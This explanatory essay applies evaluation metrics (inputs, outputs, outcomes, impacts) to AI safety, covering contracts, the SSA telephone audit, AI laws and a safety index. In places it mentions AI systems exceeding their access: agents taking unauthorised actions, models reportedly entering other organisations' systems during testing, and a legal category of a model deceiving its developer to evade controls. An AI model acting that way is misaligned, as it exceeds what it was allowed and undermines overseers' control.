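# Input, output, outcome and impact metrics for measuring AI safety performance

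## Inputs, outputs, outcomes and impacts: what each tier measures

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or by acting in ways their developers never intended. People who fund, regulate or depend on that effort use metrics to judge its progress. For example, a funder may want to know whether a grant achieved anything, and a regulator may want grounds for leaving a product on the market.

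The metrics fall into four tiers. An input is a resource that goes into safety work, such as money, staff or computing power. An output is what the work directly produces, such as completed safety tests or published reports. An outcome is the state of the world that the work aims to change, such as the rate of harmful incidents. An impact is the difference between the actual outcome and the one that would have occurred without the work. The outcome without the work, called the counterfactual, can't be observed, so someone has to estimate it.

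This vocabulary comes from programme evaluation, the study of whether public services and aid projects work. The US Congress wrote two of the terms into law in 1993. The text reproduced in Justia's *2014 US Code* (2014) defines an output measure as a "tabulation, calculation, or recording of activity or effort", and an outcome measure as an assessment of a programme's results against its intended purpose. Because outcomes are judged against the programme's own aim, a programme can meet that aim even when everybody else's results improved just as much.

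GAO, the US Congress's audit office, similarly lists staffing and resources as inputs, direct products and services as outputs, and the results of those products and services as outcomes. Its list leaves out impact, which it treats as the subject of a separate kind of study. GAO's *Program Evaluation* (2021) defines performance measurement as the continuous monitoring of a programme's progress, and an impact evaluation as a study that estimates what would have happened without the programme.

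### The logic model

A logic model is a diagram that links the tiers in an assumed chain of cause and effect. Resources make work possible, the work yields products, and the products change something in the world. Aid agencies use a similar tool, the logical framework. The OECD and Islamic Development Bank's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024) gives that framework five elements, with "activities" between inputs and outputs. Running a safety test is an activity, and a finished test is an output. The four-tier scheme combines the two, which rarely matters. The framework also includes the assumptions and risks on which success depends. These are important because the causal links in such a diagram are guesses until someone checks them.

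Douglas Besharov, a professor of public policy at the University of Maryland, described a chain of inputs, outputs, outcomes and impacts at a 2011 conference on public management in Moscow. Inputs are things like staff and facilities, outputs are things like hours of service, and outcomes and impacts are the short-term and long-term effects on clients, respectively. Managers conventionally watch inputs and outputs, but Besharov argued that outputs do not necessarily lead to the desired outcomes, and that outcomes do not always lead to long-term effects. *Improving the Quality of Public Services* (Besharov, Barabashev and colleagues, 2013) summarises the talk.

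A job-training centre can fail in three ways. It can hire teachers and rent classrooms but enrol too few trainees, so that the inputs produce hardly any output. It can run a full timetable of classes in a skill that no local employer wants. Or its graduates can find work but lose it within a year. A funder who looked only at the timetable could not tell the last two cases from a real success.

A lot of reporting stops at inputs and outputs. Besharov and colleagues recount that, at the same conference, Christina Standerfer and Joseph Schaefer complained that the standard government grant report and the data behind charity-rating sites such as Charity Navigator cover "dollars and widgets", meaning balance sheets and units of service.

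Besharov proposed choosing earlier measures that have well-supported links to long-term effects. Measuring the long-term effects directly would avoid relying on links that can fail, but those effects usually arrive too late to guide management.

### Two meanings of "impact"

Impacts differ from outcomes in time and breadth. Besharov defines an impact as whatever comes last. OECD/IsDB use the word in much the same way, defining outcomes as the short-term and medium-term effects of a project's outputs, and impacts as the project's ultimate effects or longer-term changes, good or bad, intended or not.

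The other meaning has no clock in it. White (2009), in *Some Reflections on Current Debates in Impact Evaluation*, states it in symbols. Let Y be the indicator of interest, for example a school test score. Y₁ is its value with the programme and Y₀ its value without. Then

impact = Y₁ − Y₀

Research to Action's *Monitoring and evaluation* (2016) traces this definition to statistics and econometrics, and lists it and the OECD's as the two most widely used in international development. White considers studies that use either definition useful, but notes that the long-term definition allows a large number of studies to be called "impact evaluations" even though many of them state that they cannot clearly identify impact. ECG's *A Note on "Impact" and "Impact Evaluation" in the Public Sector GPS*, part of an evaluation standard for development banks, replaces the word "impact" with plain descriptions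 such as "long-term effects" and "results attributable to the project".

Long-term change and difference from the counterfactual are separate meanings of "impact". A change that lasts for decades might have happened anyway, while a programme can make a difference within a week. In *Impact Evaluation of Development Interventions* (2017), a guide for the Asian Development Bank, Howard White and David Raitzer explain that evaluators can measure a programme's effects at any level, not only against long-term goals. Besharov kept the word "impact" for long-term effects, but argued that managers should also judge short-term outcomes against a counterfactual.

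From here on, *impact* means Y₁ − Y₀, however soon or late the difference appears. Inputs, outputs and outcomes are things that happen, roughly in that order, whereas an impact is a comparison that can in principle be made anywhere along the chain. OECD/IsDB use the term "additionality" for this, and apply it to inputs and activities as well as results. A safety funder has good reason to ask about additionality, because if the developer would have hired the same staff anyway, the grant added no staff. The impact tier, though, concerns differences in outcomes.

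### An invented example

Suppose a funder pays a developer to reduce unauthorised actions by its AI agents. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks on its own, using tools such as a web browser or a company's email. An unauthorised action is one that nobody gave the agent permission to take, such as deleting files unrelated to its task. The case and its figures are fictional.

The inputs are safety staff and computing power. The outputs are completed tests, in which staff give an agent a task and check whether it takes unauthorised actions. The outcome is the number of unauthorised actions per million sessions of real use, which fell from 40 before the programme to 25 afterwards.

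A second developer, with similar products and customers, had no such programme. Its rate also started at 40, and fell to 30. Perhaps models were getting better across the industry, or customers had learned to write clearer instructions.

| | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with the programme | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| Similar developer without it | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Difference between the two falls | | | 5 |

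If the second developer shows what would have happened to the first without the programme, then Y₁ is 25, Y₀ is 30, and the programme's impact was to prevent 5 unauthorised actions per million sessions. The total improvement was 15, so two-thirds of it would have happened anyway. That assumption is a strong one, and estimating counterfactuals takes specialised skill.

The developer could honestly report a fall of 15, because its logs contain the 40 and the 25, but the 30 cannot be derived from those logs. According to ADB's guide, monitoring systems produce factual data about what happened, and such data cannot show what difference the project made. Treating the whole fall as the programme's effect also distorts estimates of efficiency, which GAO defines as the ratio of a programme's inputs to its outputs or outcomes. A funder who divided the programme's cost by 15 instead of 5 would put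 the cost of each prevented action at a third of its true value.

A programme can have a positive impact even when the outcome gets worse. If both developers' agents instead took on longer and riskier tasks, the first developer's rate might rise from 40 to 45 while the second's rose from 40 to 55. The first developer's outcome would be worse, but its programme would have prevented 10 unauthorised actions per million sessions. Something similar can happen when a programme takes on harder cases. Invest in Results' *Reasons for Caution and Optimism* includes the observation that serving underserved children might raise a programme's net impact, though perhaps not its gross outcomes.

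Some agencies make only a rough correction. The US Economic Development Administration funds projects in economically challenged communities and counts the jobs that those projects create or retain. According to the White House's *Performance Measure Examples*, it then discounts the count by 25 percent for outside factors such as the state of the economy, because a study found that its money was responsible for 75 percent of the jobs. A count of 1,000 jobs therefore becomes 750. This is much better than claiming all 1,000, and it takes little work. But the discount is accurate only while the agency's share stays at 75 percent, and there's no particular reason for that share to be the same in a boom and a slump. In the agent example, the same discount would credit the developer with 11.25 of the 15, more than double its real impact.

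### What changes along the chain

Measures nearer the impact end of the sequence tend to be closer to the goal, less under the developer's control, and slower to produce data than those nearer the input end.

The tiers differ first in how closely they measure what the funder wants, which is agents that do less harm. A bigger safety budget is compatible with any rate of unauthorised actions. The number of completed tests is a somewhat closer measure, but a thousand tests of situations that agents never meet in practice will leave the rate unchanged. The rate itself is closer still, and impact measures whether the programme made agents any safer, which is presumably what the funder wanted to know. Even these measures can miss differences in harm, because a simple count gives equal weight to opening the wrong folder and wiping a customer's database. OECD/IsDB note that an indicator is always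 approximate and needs interpretation, even when assessed accurately.

The developer's control decreases from inputs to impacts. The developer decides how many people to hire and, for the most part, how many tests to run. OECD/IsDB comes close to making control part of the definition of an output, describing outputs as within the control of the team doing the work and attributable to it. The boundary between outputs and outcomes can still be unclear. The White House examples class the average time that a patent application spends pending as an output of the patent office, though an applicant might well call a shorter wait an outcome. Other people also affect measures of what happens outside the developer's organisation. For example, the rate of unauthorised actions by agents depends on what customers ask the agents to do and on outsiders who try to trick them.

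Impact depends on all of that and on the comparison. Had the second developer's rate dropped to 22 instead of 30, the programme would appear to have made things worse by 3, even though the first developer had done nothing differently. But subtracting the second developer's fall removes the effect of anything that changed both companies' rates equally, such as an industry-wide improvement in models. An impact figure can therefore be a fairer measure of what a developer achieved, even though the developer has less control over it.

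Later tiers usually take longer to measure. The funder knows the budget on the day it signs, and the number of completed tests as soon as staff finish them. The outcome can be measured only after enough use. In 100,000 sessions, a rate of 25 unauthorised actions per million sessions produces an average of 2.5, and a rate of 30 produces an average of three, so the two rates are hard to distinguish in early figures. Outcomes that develop slowly can take far longer to measure. In the White House examples, the Economic Development Administration measures jobs at intervals of three, six and nine years. An impact figure requires both the outcome and comparison data, so it cannot be available before the outcome is. But a research report, which is an output, may take years, and a developer with hundreds of millions of sessions a day could have a usable incident rate within a day.

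The chain is not a ranking with impact at the top. *Measuring Social Change* (Ebrahim, 2023) lists the belief that long-term outcomes are worth more than short-term outputs among the unquestioned assumptions behind the social sector's push for impact. The same caution applies to the agent example. An engineer deciding what to fix this week can't use a figure that is due next year, however close that figure is to the goal.

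A leading indicator changes before the result does, early enough for someone to act on it. A lagging indicator records the result after it has happened. For the developer, the share of tests in which an agent oversteps could be a leading indicator, and the rate of unauthorised actions in real use is a lagging one. GAO similarly says that routine performance measurement can serve as an early warning system because it is continuous. But the test results are useful as a warning only if agents that fail the tests behave worse in real use than agents that pass.

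## How performance-based contracts pay for results

A funder can use any of the four tiers to monitor a programme or to set the terms of a contract. In a performance-based contract, payment, extension or renewal depends at least partly on measured performance. If the measures are outcomes instead of outputs, it is an outcome-based contract. Much of the experience with both comes from the US federal government, which has been trying since 1980 to buy results instead of effort.

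### From effort to outcomes

Under a cost-plus contract, the buyer pays for inputs by reimbursing what the contractor spends on staff and materials, and adds a fee. The Federation of American Scientists' *Outcome-Based Contracting Reorients Government IT Acquisition Around Public Value and Mission Results* describes early federal purchasing as based on detailed specifications and reimbursed inputs. A slow contractor could bill for more hours, and one that followed a bad specification exactly had still fulfilled its contract.

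Mansfield and Snider note several earlier attempts at an alternative, but date the first federal policy statement to 1980, when the Office of Federal Procurement Policy issued a pamphlet on how to write performance into service contracts. In 1991 the same office told agencies to use performance-based methods for services wherever practicable. According to the government guide *A Performance-Based Preference*, the intent is to describe "what is to be achieved, not how it is to be done". A cleaning contract written this way would require clean floors and let the contractor decide how many cleaners to use. In October 1994, officials from 27 agencies signed a pledge to support a trial of the method. The office's *Performance-Based Service Contracting Pilot Project Report* describes the trial as a test of whether the method saved money and improved performance.

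By 2001, according to GAO, agencies reported using performance-based methods for $28.6 billion of services. That was 21 percent of their spending on services, against a general goal of 20 percent of eligible spending. But the 25 of these contracts that GAO reviewed varied in how performance-based they were, so the 21 percent is a weak guide to how much money depended on results. Larry Martin, who wrote a performance-based contract for Maricopa County, Arizona, in 1982 and later became a professor of public affairs, said in American City & County's *Contracting for Performance* that the lack of a uniform definition was the field's major problem.

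The US federal government currently favours outcome-based contracting. The *Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Companion*, the FAR Council's practical guide to the federal purchasing rules, defines this as a variation of performance-based contracting that emphasises "delivery of specific, defined outcomes through a collaborative, adaptive performance framework", rather than delivery of specified services or products. Metrics are "guideposts" that the two sides can revise as they learn, and both sides share the consequences of success or failure. The council first released this part of the guide on 30 October 2025, according to the notice *FAR Overhaul* (2025). An earlier notice under the same title describes the guide as non-regulatory, so it advises contracting officers but does not bind them.

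That definition doesn't require payment to depend on outcomes. It allows any type of pricing in the FAR, so an agency could pay a fixed price regardless of results and still call the arrangement outcome-based.

The central finding of *Outcome-Based Contracting in U.S. Government* (Finkenstadt and Cummins, April 2026) is that an outcome-based strategy differs from an outcome-based contract. The strategy is a way of running a programme around measurable results, while the contract is a legal structure that links pay to defined results. Finkenstadt and Cummins define the contract as making payment contingent on delivering the outcomes, but observe that the federal guidance may not go that far, partly because budget law may limit contingent payments. They argue that agencies that confuse the strategy with the contract tend to implement both badly, and should adopt the strategy before attempting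 the contract.

The finding rests mostly on practitioners' opinions. Finkenstadt and Cummins's symposium paper *Outcome-Based Contracting* (2026) lists 14 interviews, two focus groups totalling 34 people, a survey and a roundtable of 62 executives. They acknowledge that there is too little data from actual contracts for a long-term analysis. The distinction is still useful, because the funder in the agent example could make the rate of unauthorised actions its goal, check it every month and redirect the testing accordingly, while paying the developer a fixed fee.

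### Five payment rules

A contract that ties money to a measure needs a rule that sets the payment for each possible result. To continue the invented example, suppose the developer spends $1.2 million on its programme and completes 2,000 tests.

A fixed fee is one agreed price for a defined piece of work, say $1.3 million for the year's testing. The developer keeps any savings and absorbs any overrun. Because the fee stays the same whether or not agents get safer, the contract is performance-based only if the work must meet a measured standard before payment, or if renewal depends on results. The FAR Council considers fixed prices suitable for research when the work divides into measurable milestones and the risks are reasonable. For early exploratory work, it often prefers to reimburse costs, but warns that this gives contractors little incentive to control them.

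The funder might instead pay a price per unit, such as $650 for each completed test, which also comes to $1.3 million. The developer then earns more by completing more tests, and earns most by completing more of the cheapest ones. How much this matters depends on how close the unit is to what the buyer wants. Rolls-Royce sells airlines hours of engine thrust instead of parts and repairs, and an hour of working engine is very nearly what an airline wants. Finkenstadt and Cummins cite an analysis of 305 engines that associated such contracts with 25 to 40 percent higher reliability. A completed safety test is much further from what the funder wants.

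A threshold bonus pays a lump sum for reaching a target and nothing for missing it. If the funder offers $1.3 million for a rate of 25 or lower, a developer at 25 gets the full amount and a developer at 26 gets nothing. Lowering the rate from 25 to 10 earns no more. A developer stuck at 35 with a month left has little financial reason to keep trying.

A sliding scale pays in proportion to the result, so every improvement earns something. The funder could offer $100,000 for each reduction of one unauthorised action per million sessions, and cap the total to protect its budget. But a sensible scale can still be tied to the wrong measure. Finkenstadt and Cummins, drawing on a 2025 GAO audit, describe contracts for the F-35 fighter that paid part of the on-time fee for deliveries up to 60 days late. Contractors collected hundreds of millions of dollars in incentive fees while delivering late,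 and many of the aircraft were not ready for combat. In early 2025, about 52 percent of the F-35A fleet was mission-capable, against a target of 80 percent.

A holdback is part of a payment that the funder keeps until a later result is known. The funder could pay 80 percent of the $1.3 million when the tests are finished, and release the remaining $260,000 only if the rate in real use has fallen six months later. One contract can then pay for both an output and an outcome. The developer gets most of its money in time to pay its staff, and the funder still has some leverage if the tests prove useless.

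### One programme, four prices

The payment rule and the tier are separate choices. The table below shows how much the same year of work would earn at each tier, using a plausible payment rule for each.

| Tier | What the funder measures | Payment rule | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $1.2 million of costs | Costs plus a fixed fee of $100,000 | $1.3 million |
| Output | 2,000 completed tests | $650 per test | $1.3 million |
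| Outcome | Fall of 15 points | $100,000 per point | $1.5 million |
| Impact | Fall of 5 points more than the similar developer's | $100,000 per point | $0.5 million |

At the same rate per point, the outcome contract pays three times as much as the impact contract. The extra $1 million pays for ten points that the similar developer achieved without a programme. England's Troubled Families Programme, which paid local councils partly by results, had the same problem.

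The developer would lose $700,000 on the impact contract and would refuse to sign if it foresaw the loss, so the contract isn't a bargain. To cover its costs, the developer needs $240,000 per point of impact, or $80,000 per point of outcome. If bidders could predict both falls correctly, competition would push the two contracts towards the same total price.

The contracts pay different amounts when predictions are wrong. If rates fall by 15 points across the whole industry and the programme has no effect, the outcome contract still pays $1.5 million, while the impact contract pays nothing.

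### Who bears the risk

Under a cost-plus contract, the funder bears nearly all the risk. If the tests take twice as long as planned, the funder pays for the extra time. A fixed fee or a price per test moves the risk of overruns to the developer. This is reasonable because the developer runs the tests and can act to limit delays.

Under payment for outcomes, the developer can also gain or lose money because of what customers and attackers do. Payment for impact cancels out industry-wide changes, but it exposes the developer to events specific to the comparison company and to errors in estimating the counterfactual. In general, the closer the paid metric is to the impact end of the chain, the more the payment depends on events outside the contractor's control, and the higher the price a contractor will ask.

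Chance can make performance bonuses more expensive. Suppose the threshold bonus requires a rate of 25 or lower, measured over a million sessions, and incidents occur independently. A developer whose true rate is exactly 25 will record 25 or fewer incidents only about 55 percent of the time. A developer whose true rate is 30 will win the bonus about one time in five. The first developer would need a bonus of roughly $2.2 million to break even on average for work that costs $1.2 million. It would probably ask for more to compensate for the risk of losing $1.2 million.

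More data would stop the developer at 30 from earning the payment by luck, but the one exactly on the target would still have close to an even chance of missing it. A sliding scale avoids this all-or-nothing result, but a chance error of five incidents, typical at this volume, would still move the payment by $500,000.

Finkenstadt and Cummins report that outcome-based contracts generally shift risk to the seller. But in a survey they cite of 259 buyers and sellers of industrial services, sellers on average saw contracts tied to economic results, such as cost savings, as no riskier than contracts tied to keeping equipment available. They suggest that more freedom over methods and better-aligned incentives make up for the added responsibility. The exception was innovative products, where sellers had little experience of how the product would behave in a customer's hands. AI agents seem much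 closer to these products than to established ones.

### The Social Security telephone contract

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) pays retirement and disability benefits, and tens of millions of people rely on its national telephone line. In February 2020 it hired Verizon to design, build and run a replacement for its ageing telephone systems. SSA OIG's *The Social Security Administration's Administration of the Next Generation Telephony Project Contract* (2025), an audit by the agency's inspector general, gives the fullest account of what went wrong.

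The Federation of American Scientists describes the contract's technical specifications as long and prescriptive, down to requiring compatibility with an old version of Internet Explorer. The contract also set standards for running the finished system, including 99.999 percent availability and 90 percent user satisfaction, and SSA OIG found these standards adequate. But it had no robust quality standards with financial consequences for the design and building stages. It required Verizon to keep nine key jobs filled, with a 95 percent retention rate, but SSA could not penalize the company when four of the nine were vacant in the autumn of 2023.

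The Federation of American Scientists lists three things that mattered to callers: how long they took to reach a representative, whether the first call settled the matter, and how long the whole request took. The contract's performance framework also did not adequately cover any of these.

SSA got six separate queues instead of the single national queue it expected. Calls couldn't move between them, so the system could cut off callers in one queue after its staff had gone home, even when staff on another were free. SSA's engineers had raised the problem when they first reviewed the design, but the agency relied on Verizon's assurances until its own testing confirmed the fault in 2023. By then the temporary system was failing so badly that SSA let Verizon go ahead despite the fault.

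According to SSA OIG, that decision left the agency without leverage. SSA's policy is to reserve at least 20 percent of payment for final inspection and acceptance, but this contract lacked the performance-based payment schedule described in the agency's handbook. SSA did withhold more than $15 million over disputed invoice items. By March 2025 it had paid over $160 million for the system, and a 20 percent holdback on that sum would have been $32 million.

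Verizon's *Response to SSA OIG Audit No. 022324* (2025) argues that the disputed criteria were never in the contract and that SSA tried to add them after the award. Verizon also blames SSA for part of the delay and maintains that the contract's only test for acceptance was 30 days of successful operation. SSA insists that it never formally accepted the system. Verizon and the inspector general agree that a buyer who wants to enforce a standard has to put it in the contract.

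Sources disagree about how the contract ended and what SSA paid. The Federation of American Scientists reports that SSA paid the remainder of a $125 million contract when it stopped the work. SSA OIG, working from a list of paid invoices, counted the $160 million and another $58.6 million for the temporary system, and in April 2025 said the final payment was still under negotiation. Verizon denies that SSA terminated the contract, and says SSA moved its callers to another platform in August 2024 and later declined to renew. SSA OIG's figures are safer to rely on, and by its account Verizon had lost the renewal and was still owed the disputed invoices, but had faced no penalty linked to how long callers waited.

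Waiting time was itself hard to measure consistently. SSA's main measure, the average speed of answer, rose from about 20 minutes in the 2019 financial year to more than 30 in 2024, when the agency was using Verizon's system. Verizon objects that the old system disconnected callers when too few staff were available, and that the average left out those calls. Its own system kept more of those callers in the queue, which raised the average even if more of them eventually got through.

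The opposite happened on the platform that replaced Verizon's. The published average wait fell from 30 minutes in January 2025 to 7 in September, but according to SSA OIG's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), that average included a wait of zero minutes for anyone who accepted the first offer of a callback. In September, callers who stayed on hold waited 19 minutes on average, and those who chose a callback waited about 62.

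Over the financial year, staff handled 23.8 million calls by callback, after an average wait of 108.6 minutes, and 9.3 million from hold. Counting both callback and hold waits, callers who reached an employee waited roughly an hour and a half on average, while the published average for the year was 15 minutes. The published average excluded about 25 million calls that ended without service. In July 2025, SSA removed callback waits from its performance website.

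The Social Security Administration (2025) welcomed the audit for finding its metrics accurate and its service improved, whereas critics quoted in Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) call the metrics misleading. Both have a point. SSA calculated the figure correctly by its own definition, and between January and September the average hold fell from 100 minutes to 19 and the average callback wait from 152 to 62. Waiting for a callback is less unpleasant than listening to hold music, so it would be fair to give those minutes less weight, but SSA gave them no weight at all.

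Suppose SSA had paid a telephone supplier on a sliding scale for cutting this average. The supplier could have earned money by steering callers towards callbacks. It would also have profited in July 2025, when SSA began assigning about 1,000 field-office employees a day to the phones and the average dropped from 13.3 minutes to 7.5. It would have lost money the previous winter, during a surge in calls that SSA attributed to a new benefits law.

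## What AI developers are asked to measure

AI developers do most of their safety reporting because of laws and voluntary commitments, not contracts. The main demands in the US and Europe come from California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

Sorting developers' duties by tier takes some judgement. A duty concerns outputs if it requires the developer to do or produce something, such as a test, a document or a safeguard. It concerns outcomes if it requires information about harm or dangerous behaviour that has occurred.

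### Two state laws

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers who train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws, computing power and revenue only determine who has to comply. The law does not require developers to disclose how much money, staff or computing power they devote to safety, and the documents they must give the state do not depend on those amounts.

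Those documents are outputs. A large developer must publish and follow a framework of written procedures for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The framework must describe how the developer decides that a model is dangerous and how it responds, but the developer chooses the thresholds.

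With each new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

The law covers outcomes by requiring incident reports. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of critical incident require actual harm: a catastrophe as defined above, a loss of control that injures or kills someone, and tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) that injures or kills someone. The fourth kind doesn't require harm.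 It occurs when a model, outside a test designed to provoke deception, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

This leaves out a lot, including the theft of a model's weights if nobody gets hurt. An analysis for the California Legislature lists an amendment to the bill that limited some categories of incident to those that cause harm. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation during testing. An intrusion like that isn't a critical safety incident in itself. The unauthorised actions in the invented example aren't either, unless one of them meets the same high threshold, so the developer there wouldn't have to disclose its rate of 25 per million sessions.

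The reports would be hard to turn into a rate anyway. The state's form must include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, but it doesn't have to include how much people used the model. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and governor an annual summary. The data in it will be anonymised and aggregated, so customers will find it hard to compare developers.

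A California law lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a materially false statement, doesn't report an incident or breaks its own framework. These penalties can apply even if the developer's models have never hurt anyone. Causing an incident is not itself a violation, so a developer that met all these requirements would owe nothing under this law after a catastrophe, although victims could still sue it under other laws.

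New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and borrows most of California's wording, so its duties fall into the same tiers. According to a summary by the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the biggest difference is how quickly developers must report incidents. They must report a critical incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or knowing enough to reasonably believe so. Large developers must also file a statement of who owns them, which does not measure safety. A new state office can require further reporting, including information after an incident, so New York could collect more outcome data without passing another law.

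The RAISE Act's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the earlier figures as $10 million and $30 million. California's legislature also cut its maximum penalty, from $10 million to $1 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that New York's final act dropped the third-party audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts.

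The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* states that its intent is "to create more transparency", and that collective safety depends partly on developers taking due care. SB 53 contains nearly the same sentence. Neither legislature aimed to set a specific level of safety, and a focus on documents is reasonable given the aim of transparency.

### The EU code

The EU's code of practice gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Its safety and security chapter contains ten commitments covering the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk". Most of these commitments concern outputs. A company that signs has to write a safety framework, identify and analyse risks, decide whether they are acceptable, add safeguards, and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, normally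 by the time of release.

The chapter also explicitly covers inputs by requiring management to ensure that the people responsible for systemic risk get appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. The code sets no minimum for any of these, so a company has wide discretion in deciding what is "appropriate".

The code covers more outcomes than the state laws do. A single death can count as a serious incident, even without loss of control or catastrophic harm. Deadlines for a first report range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms. A company must report a death to the AI Office within ten days of learning that its model was involved.

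There is no separate penalty for breaking the code, but the AI Act binds companies whether or not they sign the code. The European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for one violation.

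### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that calls for four layers of control. Under the accord, each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, appoint an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check it too, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results.

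The monitoring, checks and audits are outputs. The internal team and the board committee are partly inputs, because they are people the company assigns to safety, though the accord doesn't specify how many. One clause comes close to an outcome, since Mascellino describes it as saying that companies should ensure their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. This is almost the funder's goal in the invented example, but the accord has no provision for counting how often models do this.

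National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the document imposes no penalties for noncompliance and names no agency to supervise companies. Trump called it "morally binding", and it raises the possibility of turning its steps into law later. The accord doesn't define who qualifies as an independent auditor or require companies to publish the audits. Its text, as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, promises customers and the public "confidence that the technology is operating as intended". Without the audit reports, the public would have to rely on the companies' own claims.

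| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | None | None | Appropriate staff, money, information and computing power | Internal team and board committee |
| Outputs | Framework, model reports, risk summaries | Framework, model reports, risk summaries | Framework, risk analysis, safeguards, model reports | Monitoring, internal checks, outside audits |
| Outcomes | Critical incidents, within 15 days | Critical incidents, within 72 hours | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days | None measured |
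| Impacts | None | None | None | None |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | AI Act fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | None |

### The AI Safety Index

Outsiders also grade developers. The best-known report card is the *AI Safety Index*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The Summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains.

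The count below follows the Institute's short definitions. It includes policies and public positions as outputs because a company produces them.

| Domain | Inputs | Outputs | Outcomes | Impacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Current Harms | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Safety Frameworks | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Existential Safety | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Governance & Accountability | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
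| Information Sharing | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 34 | 1 | 0 |

The two inputs are bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding flaws, and support for external safety research, such as funding and model access. The only outcome is the record of major safety incidents, and that indicator partly measures how the company responded.

Some of these choices are debatable. Four benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, are the hardest to classify. The Institute describes the Current Harms domain as covering "demonstrated safety outcomes", and benchmark scores make up nearly half of it. But a score measures how a model behaves in a test, which may not reflect how many people it harms in use. The Institute advises treating benchmark performance as a floor, and one of its reviewers called the domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". Military use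 of AI fits poorly in any tier because it partly concerns whom a company sells to.

Accepting the Institute's description of the whole domain, and also treating a company's culture of reporting concerns as an outcome, gives a more generous count of ten outcomes, 25 outputs and two inputs. Outputs still make up about two-thirds of the total, and there are still no impacts.

The Institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public sources and a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company in the domains that matched their expertise, using absolute standards instead of ranking the companies. They could weight the indicators within a domain as they saw fit. The Institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get the overall score. An A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a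 D 1.0 and an F zero.

Anthropic scored highest with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28, Google DeepMind with 2.01 and Meta with 1.32. No other company reached 1.0. The scorecard gives OpenAI a C, while the accompanying text gives it a C+. The discrepancy is understandable because OpenAI's score is only 0.02 below the 2.3 cutoff for a C+, and a gap that small means very little with so few graders.

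The domains are weighted equally, so if the experts had also weighted all nine indicators in Current Harms equally, the incident record would have determined one fifty-fourth of a company's overall score, or just under 2 percent. They evidently gave it more weight, because the Institute reports that documented harms lowered the grades of companies with otherwise strong benchmark results. xAI failed the domain, and reviewers cited reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to generate sexual abuse images of children. The experts' individual grades and weights are confidential, so outsiders cannot work out how much an incident lowers a company's score.

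By contrast, five indicators, including the Institute's own survey, depend mostly on whether a company has joined, signed or answered something. Signing a commitment can matter if the company then keeps it, but one reviewer dismissed some of the commitments as "generic and used only as a reference".

### Why outputs dominate

Most of the metrics in the Index and the four sets of rules are outputs, and none are impacts. Some of this is justified. A regulator who wants information when a model is released can't ask for outcomes, because nobody has used the model yet. Catastrophes are also rare, and waiting to count them would defeat the purpose of a law meant to prevent them.

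The Institute also chose indicators for which it could find evidence that distinguished one company from another. It couldn't assess what companies invest in protecting their model weights, for example, because they rarely publish this. It acknowledges that many harms are hard to quantify, attribute to a company or compare. So the shortage of input and outcome indicators doesn't show that the Institute thinks they are unimportant. Laws that make companies publish more documents will probably make the next edition easier to compile, without doing much to fill those gaps.

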